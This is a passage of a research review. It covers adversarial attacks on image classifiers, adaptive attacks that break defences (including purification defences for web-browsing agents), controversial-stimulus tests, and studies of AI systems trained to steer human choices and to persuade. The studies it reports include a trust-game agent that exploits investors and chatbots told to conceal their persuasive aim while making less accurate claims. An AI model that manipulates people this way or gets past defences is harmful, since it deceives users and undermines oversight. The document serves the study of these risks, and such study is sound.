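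Bartoldson and colleagues also found the problem in training. The weaker attack they used to train their networks turned one picture of a horse into something people might take for a dog, or for a mixture of the two, but the training still rewarded the network for answering "horse". A score of 100 percent would therefore be a bad sign, because a network could score above the human ceiling by learning to ignore changes that people rightly notice.

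The benchmark may contain more invalid pictures than the 727 the researchers removed, because some of the 7,371 that the record network got right may also show something new. If the researchers had removed 200 such pictures as well, the network's revised score would have fallen only slightly, from 79.49 percent to 79.0.

### The estimate since 2024

In April 2026 the network of Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, with 73.71 percent. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same network. It scored 75.28 percent on AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation lowered its score to 73.10 percent.

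Adapted attacks can make a far bigger difference. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a defence that combines a network's judgements of noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions. It scored 62 percent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 11 percent under their own attack. They had first reported almost no robustness, because of a programming error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and the program measured each round's budget from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture, so changes could reach 160 levels.

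Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the error. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), he also argues that some successful attacks within the proper limit of 8 levels are not really failures of the network. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of categories, and most of the audience gave the same answers as the network, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. This supports the finding that 8 levels can be enough to make a picture invalid. But Fort had chosen the two pictures, and a short list of options can create agreement, as it did in the experiments by Dujmović and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues examined the pictures from their corrected attack and found that some of the changes made sense to the eye while others did not.

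In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people sorted photographs overlaid with a geometric mask into ten categories. They had no time limit and were right more than 93 percent of the time at every level of difficulty. This does not contradict the 2024 result, because this attack was not a small change computed from a robust network's gradient.

No later study appears to have repeated the CIFAR-10 labelling with independent raters, although Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the pictures in a public quiz for that purpose. The finding that some pictures are invalid at 8 levels seems fairly secure. It also fits the experiments on animal photographs, where attacks began to sway people at an l2 distance of about 9. Changing every value in those photographs by 8 levels would be a distance of about 12. The estimates of 7 percent invalid pictures and a 90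 percent human ceiling still rest on three people from one laboratory.

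## Robust classifiers on inputs they were not trained to resist

The networks on RobustBench were mostly trained on attacks that change each pixel value a little, and the leaderboard scores them on the same kind of attack. Other attacks can warp a photograph, draw shapes on it or cover it in artificial snow. Adversarial training should help against these too if it makes a network rely on the same things in a picture as people do, but it may help very little if it only makes the network ignore the changes used in training.

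### Eight attacks that are off limits in training

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA to measure how well classifiers resist attacks they were not trained on. They wrote nineteen attacks, all but one of them new, and selected eight for the benchmark's score. Nobody may train a network on these eight before testing it, but researchers can use the other eleven to tune a defence.

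Each attack is a function A that takes a photograph x and a list of adjustable numbers δ, and returns an altered picture:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x,\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

An ordinary attack adds δ to the pixel values. In the Snow attack, δ sets the brightness of individual snowflakes, and in the Elastic attack it sets how far each part of the picture shifts. The Wood attack overlays rings like those in a tree trunk, while Kaleidoscope scatters coloured polygons and adjusts their colours and borders. The JPEG attack changes the numbers that the JPEG format uses to rebuild each small block of an image. In every case, PGD searches for the most harmful δ, with full access to the network. This search reduces the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from about 55 percent with random settings to 1.6 percent.

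The benchmark's score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks:

$$\text{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Here f is the network, and each attack has its own budget ε_A. The benchmark dates from 2019, but the scores below include networks released in 2023, so they are from that year or later. No newer scores seem to have appeared, including any for current multimodal chat models.

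| Network | Adversarial training | No attack | Pixel attack, 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | l∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | l2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base | l∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
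| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% |

### How much of the protection carries over

Training ResNet-50 against l∞ attacks raised its accuracy under those attacks by 38.9 points. Its UA2 score, which measures accuracy under unforeseen attacks, rose by 8.4 points, about a fifth as much. The training also lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs by more than 20 points.

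Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l2 training as the stronger baseline because it gave a UA2 of 13.9 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for l∞ training. This advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, so the results seem to support a narrower conclusion. On the other seven attacks, the l∞ network averaged slightly higher, at 10.4 percent against 10.2.

The robust networks do especially badly on Kaleidoscope. In a separate test on 1,000 pictures, a small robust self-attention network's accuracy fell from 71 to 10 percent when the polygons had random settings, with no search. A small ConvNeXt-V2 without adversarial training still got 61 percent right. The robust network therefore fails on polygons in general, not only on rare settings that a search would have to find.

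DINOv2, which learned from a very large set of unlabelled pictures, has the highest average in the table without any adversarial training. Its accuracy under the pixel attack was 15.3 percent with ordinary PGD but fell to zero with the two stronger versions from AutoAttack, while the robust ResNet-50 lost only about five points. The eight unforeseen attacks also use ordinary PGD, so the 27.7 percent may overstate DINOv2's resistance too.

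An average also overstates a network's robustness when the attacker can choose among attacks. The robust ViT-base averages 25.8 percent accuracy across eight attacks, but if an attacker tried all eight on each picture, its accuracy would be at most 8.1 percent, its score on Kaleidoscope alone. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, describes a larger comparison of 16 models on nine attacks, in which accuracy against the worst attack was below random guessing even where averages had improved.

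More varied training helps. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues found that a training method that generates many kinds of noise gave a UA2 of 51.1 percent, compared with 39.8 percent for ordinary l∞ training. Adding a method that blends training pictures with abstract patterns raised another network's UA2 from 37.3 to 45.1 percent.

### The same attacks on people, and newer models

Kaufmann and colleagues also asked people to label pictures from the eight attacks. Four people chose a label for each picture from a list, and the majority answer was right for about 91 percent of the attacked pictures and 95.4 percent of the clean ones. The Glitch attack, which greys out the picture and shifts its colours in horizontal bars, was the hardest, with 80.2 percent labelled correctly. Most of the attacked pictures were therefore still valid, whereas some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures are not, which limits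 the human score there to about 90 percent.

As on CIFAR-10, people faced only transfer attacks, so the fair comparison is with a network attacked the same way. Attacks computed on ResNet-50 reduced a small ViT's accuracy from 78.5 to 60.0 percent, while attacks computed on the ViT itself reduced it to 6.5 percent. People still seem more robust to transfer attacks, since they lost about 4 points and the ViT lost 18.5, although a majority vote of four people choosing from a list will make fewer mistakes than one person without a list.

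*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence on multimodal models. It reports tests of 22 open models that link images with text, including CLIP, which several larger systems use to read images. Some versions of CLIP had been adversarially fine-tuned to resist small pixel changes. The test images were photographs of objects with a misleading word stuck on, unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified, and pictures of animals generated from prompts that a search had picked to cause errors.

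The robust versions of CLIP mostly did worse than ordinary CLIP on these pictures. They got 31.6 percent right on the photographs with misleading words and 34.2 percent on the unaltered ones, which people label correctly about 90 percent of the time. SigLIP2, a newer model without this fine-tuning, did best overall. Jia and colleagues did not test the large commercial chat models, and they attached separate components to the image-reading parts for some of the tasks, so complete systems may behave differently. Their result is still some evidence against the idea that robustness to pixel changes will spread to other inputs.

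### Attackers who know the defence

In ImageNet-UA, the defender cannot train on the attack. Researchers have learned at least as much from letting the attacker study the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works and restricted only by agreed limits such as the perturbation budget.

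Suppose a defence compresses every picture before classifying it. If an attacker doesn't know this and computes a perturbation on the classifier alone, the compression removes much of the perturbation. An attacker who knows about the compression may try to compute the gradient through it, but compression rounds numbers off, so a tiny change to a pixel usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero. Accuracy stays high in both cases, so the defence appears to work.

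To get around this, the attacker runs the picture through the real compression to get the classifier's answer, but computes the gradient as if the compression had left the picture unchanged. This gradient is roughly right because a compressed picture looks much like the original. If a defence adds random noise instead, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws of the noise to find changes that work for most draws.

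*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests such defences for AI agents that act on images of web pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, the agent was right on 40.0 percent of 60 attacked pages when the attacker did not account for the compression, and on 8.3 percent when the attacker did. With added noise as the defence, the figures were 39.6 and 12.1 percent. Testing only the first kind of attack would have made both defences look much more robust than they were.

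*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes an examination of nine defences from one conference, seven of which relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker.

Testing with adaptive attacks then became normal, but the tests were often too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. Its attacks got past all thirteen, and in most cases brought accuracy down to that of an undefended network. They were consistently simpler than the attacks in the original papers. Some inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had given the search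 a goal that didn't match fooling the network, so even a perfect search could have failed.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no program can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. A score from a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack is therefore an upper limit on robustness. The multi-resolution defence that fell from 62 to 11 percent also shows this. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a partial check. The tester builds a version of the defence with a planted adversarial example and runs the original attack on it. If the attack can't find the planted example, its failure against the real defence is only weak evidence that the defence is robust.

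### Pictures on which two networks must disagree

All of these tests take the original photograph's label as the right answer. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) does not need that label. A controversial stimulus is an image optimised so that two classifiers confidently give it different labels. At least one classifier must be wrong, whatever the right answer is, and researchers can then ask people what they see.

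For a pair of networks A and B and a pair of categories a and b, the search tries to raise

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(a\mid x),\;1-p_A(b\mid x),\;p_B(b\mid x),\;1-p_B(a\mid x)\,\}$$

where p_A(a|x) is the probability network A gives to category a being present in image x. Because the score is the smallest of the four numbers, a single weak one spoils it. If A is 95 percent sure of a 7 and 2 percent sure of a 3, while B is 90 percent sure of a 3 but still 30 percent sure of a 7, the score is 0.7. The researchers required at least 0.75.

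They started from random noise and made such images for nine networks that read handwritten digits and seven that classify CIFAR-10 pictures. Thirty people rated the digits and sixty rated the CIFAR-10 images, estimating the probability that each category was present. When both networks in a pair had standard training, the image usually showed nothing recognisable. When one had been adversarially trained with an l2 budget, traces of a recognisable digit appeared, and people tended to agree with that network.

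Still, the networks that best predicted people's ratings over all the images were ones that learn what pictures in general look like as well as how to label them. On CIFAR-10 the two robust networks ranked second, and on the controversial images alone they did about as well as the top network. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

Golan and colleagues conclude from this that a network can resist every change within a large budget and still classify other images as no person would, because the budget only covers images close to ordinary pictures. An l∞ budget of 4/255 on a picture of 224 × 224 pixels allows an l2 distance of at most about 6, while two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. Adversarial training does not directly constrain how a network labels the images that lie between them.

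### Four robust classifiers and sixty people

Reznik and colleagues applied the method to four of the stronger robust ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, which are convolutional, and ViT-B and Swin-L, which use self-attention. When both networks are robust, people often see nothing recognisable in images that start from noise, so they searched among the outputs of BigGAN, a program that generates pictures of ImageNet categories. Nearly all the resulting images contained something like an object.

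BigGAN turned a list u of 130 adjustable numbers into an image x(u). Of these, 128 controlled its appearance and two controlled how the program mixed the two categories. The search looked for the u that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(u) = -\log f_\theta(A\mid x(u)) - \log f_\phi(B\mid x(u))$$

Here f_θ and f_φ are the two classifiers' probabilities, and A and B are now the categories assigned to them, such as "lion" for the first and "garbage truck" for the second. If each classifier gives its category a probability of 0.9, the objective is about 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 4.6, so the search can't succeed by raising only one of the probabilities.

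The search used no gradients, so a defence that spoils them couldn't have affected it. It tried 22 candidates at a time and drew the next 22 from around the better ones, for up to 500 rounds. The researchers used eight categories, including golden retrievers and container ships. They kept the three most controversial images for each combination of the six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of categories, or 1,008 images in all.

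Sixty people then sorted 168 images each, with ten people judging each image and no time limit. They chose between the two target categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the two labels came from opposing classifiers.

| Classifier | Agreement with people on images made with it |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
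| ViT-B | 48.6% |

The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a participant's choice 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, so the images were not simply too confusing to judge. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45 to 55 percent of the time, where random guessing would give 50 percent. The classifiers did no better when people said they were certain.

Giving people only a few options can make them agree, as in the experiments on fooling images. But the classifiers' answers were limited to the same two options, so the short list doesn't explain why they did no better than chance.

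A measure that accounts for confidence showed a weak positive relation for the two convolutional networks and no statistically reliable relation for the other two.

### What the selection of images guarantees

The chance-level result is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it first appears, because the experiment included an image only if the two classifiers used to produce it disagreed. Every answer a person gave therefore matched exactly one of them. For each pair, the two classifiers' rates of agreement with people must add up to 100 percent, and the average over all four classifiers must be about 50 percent, however good or bad they are.

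The construction did not force each classifier to score 50 percent, though. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with a realistic amount of disagreement. That classifier matched 85 to 88 percent of the simulated answers on its own images, which would leave about 38 percent on average for the other three. In the real experiment, none of the four had a similar lead over the others.

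The 50 percent figure also does not measure how often these classifiers disagree with people on ordinary pictures. Two classifiers could agree with people on nearly everything and have different rare weaknesses. A search like this one would collect images from both sets of weaknesses, and each classifier might again match people about half the time. The result does show that a search can find such images for all four classifiers.

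Reznik and colleagues therefore also tested each classifier on the images made with the other three, and agreement with people rose to between 64.6 and 72.0 percent. They then tested 17 more robust classifiers from RobustBench, which had played no part in making or choosing the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Chance agreement would be 50 percent, so the classifiers were about 17 points above chance and people about 31.

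This is a fairer comparison, but it still favours people. The search had optimised every image against robust classifiers, some of them similar in design to the 17, and weaknesses often carry over between similar networks. Nobody had optimised an image against a person. If someone could search for images on which two particular viewers disagree, those two would also disagree on every image the search kept, and the human figure would be much worse.

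All 21 classifiers were robust, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training brought their categories closer to people's or moved them further away. The earlier work by Golan and colleagues suggests that the training brings them closer, as do the attacks on robust networks that also change what people see.

### Measuring robustness and agreement separately

Among the 17 classifiers, those that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more. The correlations between agreement with people and size, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically reliable. Seventeen classifiers are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and all came from the upper part of the leaderboard. Still, a developer who has only a RobustBench score has little reason to expect that raising it will bring the network's categories closer to people's.

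To show more than resistance within a budget, an evaluation would need at least two further kinds of test. One would use attacks outside the budget, made by an attacker who knows the defence, and report the worst result as well as the average. The other would ask people to judge images on which networks disagree. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) illustrates why the choice of images matters. It compared six networks' judgements of how different two faces looked, and one network matched people significantly better than the rest on images chosen to make the networks disagree.

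Human judgements of this kind are inexpensive. Reznik and colleagues paid $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, so paying the 60 people whose answers they analysed cost roughly $240. Their search needs only a classifier's output probabilities, so an outside tester could run it on a system with secret parameters if the owner shares those probabilities.

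## Systems trained to steer human choices and beliefs

The networks used to attack human vision had learned from photographs, with no data on how people respond to an attack. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead trained a network on records of people playing simple games until it could predict a player's next move. They then trained a second program to control that network, and used it on new people.

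### An opponent trained on a model of the player

The network that imitates the player is a small recurrent network, which keeps a running internal state as it works through a sequence. After each round it takes in the player's last choice, the result and whatever is now on the screen. It then updates its state and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts its parameters Θ to minimise

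$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log \pi^{n}_{t}(a^{n}_{t})$$

where a is the choice that player n made in round t, and π is the probability the network had given to that choice. If the network gave 0.9 to what the player did, the round adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gave 0.1, the round adds 2.3.

In the second stage, the researchers froze this network and trained the opponent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn it the most points over a whole game. The opponent earned points when the imitation player did what the researchers wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with people.

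When the opponent played a real person, the network tracked that person's choices, and the opponent used the network's internal state to decide what to do next. This is still a transfer attack, because the opponent trained on a stand-in for real people. But in two of the three games, the opponent adapted to the individual during play, which none of the attacks on human vision did.

The network that stood in for people had learned only from games without an opponent. A good opponent may push people into situations that were rare in those games, where the network's predictions could be poor. Dezfouli and colleagues kept the networks very small to limit this problem, so a better stand-in might have produced larger effects.

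### Equal rewards at unequal times

In the first game, people chose between a left and a right square, then saw a smiling face (worth one cent) or a sad one. Before each choice, the opponent set whether each square would pay. Its objective was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. A player who always chose the same square would therefore collect 25 rewards, whichever square it was.

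The 157 players chose the target 70 percent of the time. The researchers compared this with an even split of 50 percent, not with a separate group whose rewards came at random times.

A simulated game against the imitation player shows the opponent's strategy. At the start, the opponent assigned rewards to the target square round after round, until the player had settled on it. It then began assigning rewards to the other square in rounds when the player was very unlikely to choose it. These rewards counted towards the required 25, but the player never saw them. Meanwhile, the opponent rewarded choices of the target only now and then, which saved rewards for later and hardly weakened the player's preference. When the player did try the other square, the opponent assigned rewards to the target more often for a few rounds, until the player came back.

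Let p_t be the probability that a player chooses the target in round t. If the target pays in the set of rounds A and the other square pays in the set B, with 25 rounds in each, the player can expect to see

$$\sum_{t\in A} p_t \;\text{ rewards from the target and }\; \sum_{t\in B} (1-p_t) \;\text{ from the other square.}$$

Someone who chooses at random sees, on average, 12.5 rewards from each square. If the target gives rewards when p_t is 0.8 and the other square gives them when p_t is 0.9, the player sees an average of 20 rewards from the target and 2.5 from the other square, and so has good reason to prefer the target.

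In a second simulation, the imitation player tended to try the other square once, get nothing and return to the target in the next round. The opponent learned to wait for one of these failed attempts and then immediately put the reward on the other square.

These tactics depend on the kind of player. The researchers also trained an opponent against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates each option's value and updates the estimate after every result. That opponent made Q-learning choose the target 73.4 percent of the time, but made the network that imitates people choose it only 58.1 percent of the time. The opponent trained on the human imitation made an imitation of Q-learning choose the target 55.2 percent of the time.

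Much of the effect carried over from the imitation player to people. The opponent reached 76.4 percent against the imitation player, 26.4 points above an even split, and moved people about three quarters as far from an even split. Much less of the effect carried over in the side-by-side picture tests by Veerabadran and colleagues, where the smallest alterations swayed people far less than they swayed a network. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the imitation player had an obvious advantage as a stand-in for people because it was trained on their choices in the same game.

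### Late mistakes and misplaced trust

The second game tested self-control. People saw 350 symbols and had to press a key for the common kind, which made up 90 percent, and hold back for the rare kind. The opponent could change only the order of the symbols and received no information about the player. The 139 people in this test made 11.7 errors on average, 23 percent more than the average of 9.5 when the rare symbols came at random. The researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, for performing very badly.

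The opponent put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake. Putting all of them there would probably have backfired, because people would have needed to stay alert only briefly.

The third game involved trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them with the opponent. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the opponent returned none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled amount. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one opponent to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

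The selfish opponent began with generous repayments, since people invest more after getting more back. It then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Over 209 games it earned significantly more than the fair opponent or a partner that repaid random amounts. Over 155 games the fair opponent left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two. The researchers plotted these differences but gave no figures for them, so their size is harder to judge than in the other games.

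The fair opponent also had to influence the investor. If the investor puts in 10 of their 20 units, the opponent receives 30 and can return about 10, which leaves both with about 20. If the investor puts in only 2, the opponent receives 6 while the investor keeps 18, and no repayment can make them equal. The fair opponent therefore made large repayments early on to encourage bigger investments. The same training method can serve an honest or a dishonest aim, depending on what the opponent is rewarded for.

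### Four ways to make a chatbot more persuasive

In these games the opponent had at most five moves to choose from, whereas a chatbot can write anything. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes chatbots persuasive. Their three experiments included a total of 76,977 adults in Britain and 19 large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots.

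Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, usually talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right. The persuasive effect is these participants' average agreement minus that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement was 10 points higher, not that 10 percent of people changed sides.

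Conversation clearly worked better than a single message. A 200-word text by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added 2.9. The researchers then separated the effects of four features:

| Change to the system | Added effect, in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 (leading models in 2025) |
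| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness, with open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, with models that AI companies had already refined | 0.6 | 9.8 |

The researchers used the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's size. Its effect was clear among models they had refined in the same way, but not among the companies' own models, which differ in other respects. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation.

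Instructing the system to use facts made it more persuasive than any of seven alternatives, including telling stories and appealing to the participant's moral values. Personal information, such as age, party and reasons for the initial opinion, added no more than a point to the persuasive effect under any method tested. That is some reassurance for people who worry about messages tailored to each voter, although the facts worked on nearly anyone.

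Choosing replies for their predicted effect is the closest of the four to an adversarial attack. The researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far people's opinions would move. In new conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This search is much weaker than PGD, which can adjust every pixel at once. If the replies' persuasiveness followed a bell curve and the scores were perfect, the best of 12 would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 20 only 1.9.

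The gain therefore depends on how much the candidate replies differ. The companies' models may have produced more similar replies, which would explain why selection helped them less. Selection raised a small open model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, matching a version of the far larger GPT-4o. Training models to copy successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

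### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 factual claims from the 2025 conversations and used a model with web search to rate each claim's accuracy. The model rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Selecting replies for persuasiveness lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 points. The most persuasive combinations of all the features had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent across all the experiments.

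The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When told to invent evidence wherever that would help, one model made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may get more of them wrong. Whatever the cause, the more persuasive systems often gave listeners less reliable information.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

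*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and several groups of people were in typed conversations. Three experiments measured opinions on ten political positions, and a fourth measured donations. Together they involved 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. The control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

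| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect, in points | Lead of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | The tournament itself | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

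The debaters included four world champions. They chose the positions that everyone argued for, and the best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coached debaters improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance. The last row of the table compares them with the AI in their own experiment. In that experiment, the AI led uncoached debaters by 6.0 points, so coached debaters were still behind it even with the measured improvement.

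The AI lost its persuasive advantage over the coached debaters when it was held to roughly their message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost at once. The limit also reduced the AI's factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the different groups and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Because the limit changed length, delay and number of claims together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

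The format favoured the AI. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Canvassers can normally be seen and heard, and none of the persuaders knew the people they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better in person or with someone who already trusts them. The result applies to typed conversations between strangers, which are fairly common in fraud and political campaigns.

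In the donation experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. So the AI's advantage extended to real money, although the sum was very small and participants had only just received it.

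### Which of these are attacks

Of these cases, only the key-pressing game clearly produced an adversarial example, which requires both a search and an error. The opponent searched for an order of symbols, and people made a few more errors, which anyone could count.

In the game with two squares, the attack was found by search, but the players made no obvious error. They preferred the square that had rewarded them more often, which was sensible given what they had seen. But the opponent controlled what they saw, and it could exploit their good reasoning because they didn't know this. Similarly, the selfish partner in the trust game repaid people generously so that it could take more from them later.

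Political conversation is harder to classify. Persuasion is usually understood as giving someone reasons to weigh, while manipulation changes what they think or do by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Someone who changes their mind after learning a relevant fact has not made a mistake, and most of the chatbots' claims in 2025 were at least roughly true. The 0-to-100 scale also has no correct answer against which to measure an error.

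The chatbots' psychological tricks were less persuasive than factual claims, but listeners' opinions did not depend much on whether those claims were true. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to listeners' sense that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People who can't tell true claims from false ones are poorly placed to weigh the reasons they are given, particularly when they receive 37 claims in 14 minutes.

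True claims can also mislead when someone selects them. Suppose there are 20 good facts on each side of a question, and a person hears 15 that all favour one side. If they believe these are a fair sample, they should conclude that the evidence is heavily one-sided. If they know the speaker would have left out anything unfavourable, they have learned only that one side has at least 15 good facts, and should change their mind much less. A barrister selects facts this way, but the jury knows which side the barrister represents.

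It therefore matters what participants knew. The 2025 consent form mentioned that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model, but the instructions to the models included "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them." Participants learned of that goal only afterwards. Many must have noticed that the model argued for one side, but the researchers had not warned them that it would select or produce facts to persuade them. In 2026, the researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI. Dezfouli and colleagues mention a consent form, but do not describe telling players that a program was arranging the game to influence them.

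Concealing the aim moves these conversations towards manipulation, even when every claim is true. Disclosure might not have protected anyone, since the 2026 paper cites evidence that labelling messages as AI-written does not make them less persuasive. The 2026 systems also did little that resembles a search. They had instructions that had proved effective in earlier experiments, but nobody optimised their replies against the listeners. It seems best to call them very capable advocates and to reserve "attack" for systems that select their words by predicted effect without regard for truth.

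### Paid conversations and later opinions

All of these participants were paid. Those in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee, yet the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes, so many apparently found it interesting. But they had signed up for a study and had nothing else to do in it. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life, where they can stop at any time or never start.

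People who have just been given arguments may also report agreement because they think the researchers want it, or because the arguments are fresh in their minds. Later surveys help to distinguish such responses from lasting changes in opinion. One month after the first 2025 experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

The 2026 experiments had longer follow-ups, and less of the effect lasted. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 listeners rated the same positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

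A remaining effect of 1.9 points is hard to explain as politeness towards researchers, so the conversations probably did change some opinions, but the effect is small. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 after some months. To have a larger effect, a campaign would need to reach far more people, reach them shortly before they vote, or talk to them repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

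## Warnings given before an AI system tries to persuade

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people talked politics with chatbots without knowing that the chatbots had instructions to change their minds. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were asking whether knowing that someone is trying to persuade them protects people, and researchers now base their warnings on that work.

### Inoculation and forewarning

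The American social psychologist William McGuire began the work on inoculation in the early 1960s. He and his colleagues picked beliefs that people take for granted and have never had to defend, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read further arguments for the belief, while others read a few objections to it, each followed by a refutation. When everyone later read a strong attack on the belief, those who had read the refuted objections held on to it much better, even when the attack used objections they had not seen before. McGuire thought that people with an unchallenged belief lack both a reason to defend it and practice in doing so, and that refuted objections provide both.

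Forewarning gives people a reason to resist persuasion but no practice in resisting it. People who know the topic and position of a coming message can prepare arguments against it, while those who know only that someone will try to persuade them can still listen more critically once the message starts. In two meta-analyses published together in 2003, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn found that forewarned people generally resisted a message more than unwarned people did after receiving it. Before the message arrived, forewarned people sometimes shifted slightly towards its position, perhaps because changing their minds early made them feel less gullible.

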